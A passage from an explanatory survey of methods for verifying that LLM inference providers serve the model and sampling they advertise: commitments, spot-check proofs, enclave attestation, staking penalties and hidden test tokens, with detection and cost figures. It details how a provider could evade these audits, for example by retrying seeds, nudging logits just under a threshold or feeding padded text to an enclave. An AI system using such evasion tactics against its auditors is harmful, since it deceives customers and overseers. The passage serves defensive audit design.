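This arithmetic holds only if the provider commits to its answer and records before it learns what the verifier will check. *Seal, Then Sample* measured what happens otherwise. An attacker forged one intermediate value in a GPT-2 computation, which made two of 25 blocks false, and kept changing the forgery until a random selection of ten blocks missed both. This took three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. If an outside source makes the random selection after the provider commits, the attacker gets only one attempt, which fails about 65% of the time. The provider must also register only one record per request, or it can prepare several and later present whichever one passes the check.

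The choice of which jobs to audit must also be unpredictable, and ideally anyone should be able to check it. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which strangers' GPUs answer requests. For each job, the worker and the market's operator sign a receipt and enter it in a public log. A public random value is released only afterwards. Hashing it together with the receipt gives a number, and the job goes to an auditor if the number is below a published limit. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator can't quietly spare a favoured worker. The audited jobs are real requests, so a worker gains nothing by learning to recognise test prompts.

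Finally, the verifier must count a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise, a provider that cheats on 1% of responses could withhold the proofs for exactly those. In 300 audits, the verifier would then get about 297 valid proofs, and the provider could blame the other three on technical trouble. This rule is fair only if honest providers almost never miss a proof. Song sets a target of at most one honest failure in about a million responses. At that rate, an honest provider would miss a proof in roughly one of every 3,500 rounds of 300 audits.

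### IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE*, from February 2026, describes an audit of this kind for closed models served in floating-point arithmetic:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision weights.
2. For each request, the server draws a seed and generates the response. It returns the text and the token count with a hash of the seed and of the logits at every step.
3. The auditor sends prompts like any other customer, waits for each response, then reveals itself and asks for a proof.
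4. The proof runs the full-precision model over the same tokens. It confirms that each token follows from the committed logits and seed, and reports how far those logits are from the full-precision ones.

One measure of that distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is about 0.094 for the coarse copy in the restaurant example. The auditor flags a response if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold at too many of its tokens.

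| Advertised model | Model served | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Same, 16-bit (honest) | 0.017% | Under 0.001% |
| Llama 3 70B | Same, 8-bit | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same, 16-bit (honest) | 0.17% | Under 0.001% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same, 8-bit | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

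The ranges cover three sets of questions. The false-alarm rate for honest responses is extrapolated from a statistical model of extreme values, because the experiments were far too small to measure a rate of one in 100,000.

A single audit will usually miss 8-bit weights, so the auditor has to repeat it. If the provider cheats on 10% of responses and the proof exposes 1% of those, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one flag. To protect honest providers, the paper's daily test fails a provider only if 3,000 audits produce four or more flags. An honest provider has at most a one in ten million chance of failing. The cheating provider fails on about 35% of days, so it is very unlikely to pass every test for a month.

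That calculation depends heavily on the 10% figure. A provider that cheats on 1% of responses would fail the daily test about once in ten years. Combining a month's audits would help, because that provider would get nine or ten flags, while an honest one should get at most one.

Recording and hashing the logits reduces an honest provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Only audited responses need proofs. In the experiments, each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the response, so 3,000 proofs a day would take as long as generating 1.2 to 2.7 million responses. That is a small addition for a service that generates a billion responses a day, but a service that generates a million would spend more time on proofs than on responses. The prototype ran the proof calculations in an Intel TDX enclave, not as zero-knowledge proofs. The method does not need GPUs with confidential mode,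 but anyone relying on the prototype has to trust Intel's hardware in a machine that the provider may own.

*IMMACULATE* targets providers that save money or overcharge, and it does not catch a provider that steers the sampling. The proof would expose a wrong temperature, because the tokens would not follow from the committed logits under the stated rule. But the server draws its own seed, so the provider can try seeds until one yields restaurant C and then produce a valid proof. A nonce from the customer would prevent this.

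It would leave another one open, because the provider could compute the correct logits, raise C's by 0.83 and commit to the altered version. C's share would rise from 9.0% to 18.5%, and the total variation would be 0.095, just under a threshold of 0.1. The paper argues that a provider gains nothing by committing to false logits, because any affordable way to get closer to the true ones would amount to a better model. That argument covers a provider that wants to avoid the cost of running the real model, but not one that runs the real model and then changes its logits.

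### Penalties in decentralized networks

In a decentralized network, many independent operators run open models, so other members can replay their work. In *VeriLLM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), each operator commits to the model's intermediate values and records the commitment on a blockchain. A verifiable random function then picks the positions that other members must recalculate and compare. The same GPUs handle both customer requests and checks, which arrive in the same format, so an operator shouldn't be able to tell which it is processing. If results disagree, any verifier can open a dispute, with a zero-knowledge proof as the last resort.

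VeriLLM needs only one honest verifier, but that verifier must carry out the check and raise the dispute. It also relies on the blockchain's programs running correctly. Like other checks of intermediate values, its comparison checks how tokens were chosen only at temperature 0 or when the verifier has the seed.

The paper estimates that verification takes about 1% as much compute as inference. That figure is the prompt's share of all tokens, which is 1% only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer, the same formula gives 89%. Prefill measurements by Karvonen and colleagues suggest that checking an answer in one pass takes roughly a fifth to a third as long as generating it.

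*EigenAI* adds a financial penalty by requiring operators to put down a deposit. If someone disputes a response, the system selects a committee of verifiers, weighted by their own deposits, who rerun the request in TEEs and compare the output byte by byte. If at least two thirds agree that it differs, the operator loses its deposit to the challenger and the verifiers. This requires a stronger assumption about the verifiers than VeriLLM does, because members with just over a third of the committee's votes can block the penalty.

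In Lin and Zhang's market, the penalty for cheating is the loss of a deposit, which is mostly the worker's own unpaid earnings. A worker who answers 2,000 requests a day and waits seven days for payment has the price of 14,000 responses at stake. If an audit detects 90% of cheating, auditing one response in 12,600 makes the expected loss from each act of cheating equal to the price of one response, which is the most a worker can save by cheating. That is 0.16 audits a day, which Lin and Zhang double to be safe. A busier worker has more at stake, so a smaller share of responses needs auditing and the number of audits a day stays the same.

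False alarms limit such penalties, because an honest worker loses everything when an audit wrongly flags it as cheating, and more auditing raises that risk. Lin and Zhang prove that if honest workers will tolerate losing 1% of their income this way, and cheating can gain up to the full price of a response, the false-alarm rate must be at most 1% of the detection rate. With a 90% detection rate, audits can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest responses they check. Comparing tokens exactly on ordinary hardware would far exceed that limit, because numerical noise could change a token in about 39% of honest 500-token answers. *IMMACULATE*'s estimated rates would meet the condition, but it detects 8-bit weights poorly and would need up to 70 times as many audits for them.

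These results assume rational workers, and they fit workers that skip computation to save money better than workers that steer responses for a commission. A worker that skips computation can't save more than the customer pays, but a restaurant's commission has no such limit. If C pays $2 for a recommendation and the response sells for one cent, the worker gains 200 times the price. The network then needs 200 times as many audits, and the tolerable false-alarm rate drops to 0.0045%.

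### Hiding a check in every request

Instead of selecting requests to check, a customer can put a small test inside each one. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) does this for open models that run on encrypted prompts. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions, which the model's attention keeps separate from the real prompt, and compares the logits returned for those tokens with precomputed ones. The logits from honest runs differed from the precomputed ones by at most 11 on the paper's scale, while those from a model changed by one further training step differed by at least 471.

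With a 100-token prompt, a provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions. The method is about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge proof for one pass of Llama 2 7B but much slower than ordinary serving, and encryption takes up almost all of the running time. If the provider samples the tokens at a temperature above 0, the hidden test does not cover the sampling, and Pal and colleagues suggest a separate small proof for it.

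### The methods compared

The table uses the best-documented version of each method. The figures marked with an asterisk can't be compared across rows. Solberg's multiple compares proving a 32-billion-weight model with serving it on the same GPU, while Song's comes from a model with about a fiftieth as many weights. The TEE figures measure throughput lost on every request, whereas a proof adds overhead only when the provider generates one.

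| Method | What the verifier needs | Claims it supports | Whom to trust | Cost to provider and verifier | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests | Answers, and reference probabilities or samples | Model and rule together; random numbers only if steering changes frequencies | Source of the reference | Provider: almost none. Verifier: often under $1 per audit* | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
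| Seed replay | Open weights, full prompt, seed, sampling code | Model and rule; random numbers if the provider could not choose the seed | Whoever runs the reference implementation | Provider: storing seeds and settings. Verifier: about a fifth to a third of generation* | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Integer proofs (Solberg) | Proof, published commitment, own nonce | All three, for the integer version of an open model | Publisher of the commitment; cryptographic assumptions | Provider: 41 to 50 times serving*. Verifier: 19 to 40 seconds* | Qwen3-32B; Llama 4 Maverick for greedy tokens only, in FlashProve |
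| Spot-check proofs (Song) | Proof, published commitment | Model and rule, up to the tolerated share of violations; not the random numbers | Whoever inspected the weights; cryptographic assumptions | Provider: about 100 to 1,000 times generation*. Verifier: 11 to 12 seconds* | Qwen3-0.6B; part of Llama 2 70B in *Seal, Then Sample* |
| TEEs | Signed reports and the expected hashes | All three, if the report covers the settings and the code uses the customer's nonce | Chip makers, code reviewers, anyone who can open the server | Provider: about 1% to 39% of throughput*. Verifier: checking signatures | Nemotron-3-Super 120B and MiniMax-M2.7, in speed tests |

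### Which methods to combine

If two checks each miss a fault 10% of the time and fail independently, both will miss it 1% of the time. But if both fail because the provider recognises the auditor, the second check adds nothing.

Spot-check proofs are good at detecting a cheaper model but poor at detecting a steered draw. Counting answers can detect steering that favours one outcome, but the customer of a closed model has no trustworthy reference to compare the counts with. A provider could supply one by proving, under its public commitment, that C's probability for a given prompt is 0.090. Customers could then detect one extra draw from about 140 answers to that prompt. This would require extending Song's system, which does not yet prove log-probabilities.

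Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs also work well together. Attestation covers every response with little overhead, and the proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. A provider with a stolen signing key could pass every attestation check while serving a smaller model, but it would fail when occasionally asked for a zero-knowledge proof. Running the proof in an enclave, as *IMMACULATE*'s prototype does, loses much of this benefit because a stolen Intel key could forge both kinds of evidence.

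*Token Inflation* (2026), a paper on overcharging, traces a weakness in many audits to the provider's control of the evidence. If an enclave counts hidden reasoning tokens but does not generate them, the provider can feed it padded text and get a valid receipt for reasoning that never took place. Log-probabilities and activation fingerprints have the same problem. A second audit of the same records doesn't help, because the check has to cover the computation that generated the text.

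Proofs and attestation overlap in a similar way when the weights are closed. Both tie answers to a published hash, so combining them doesn't help if the provider committed to the wrong weights.
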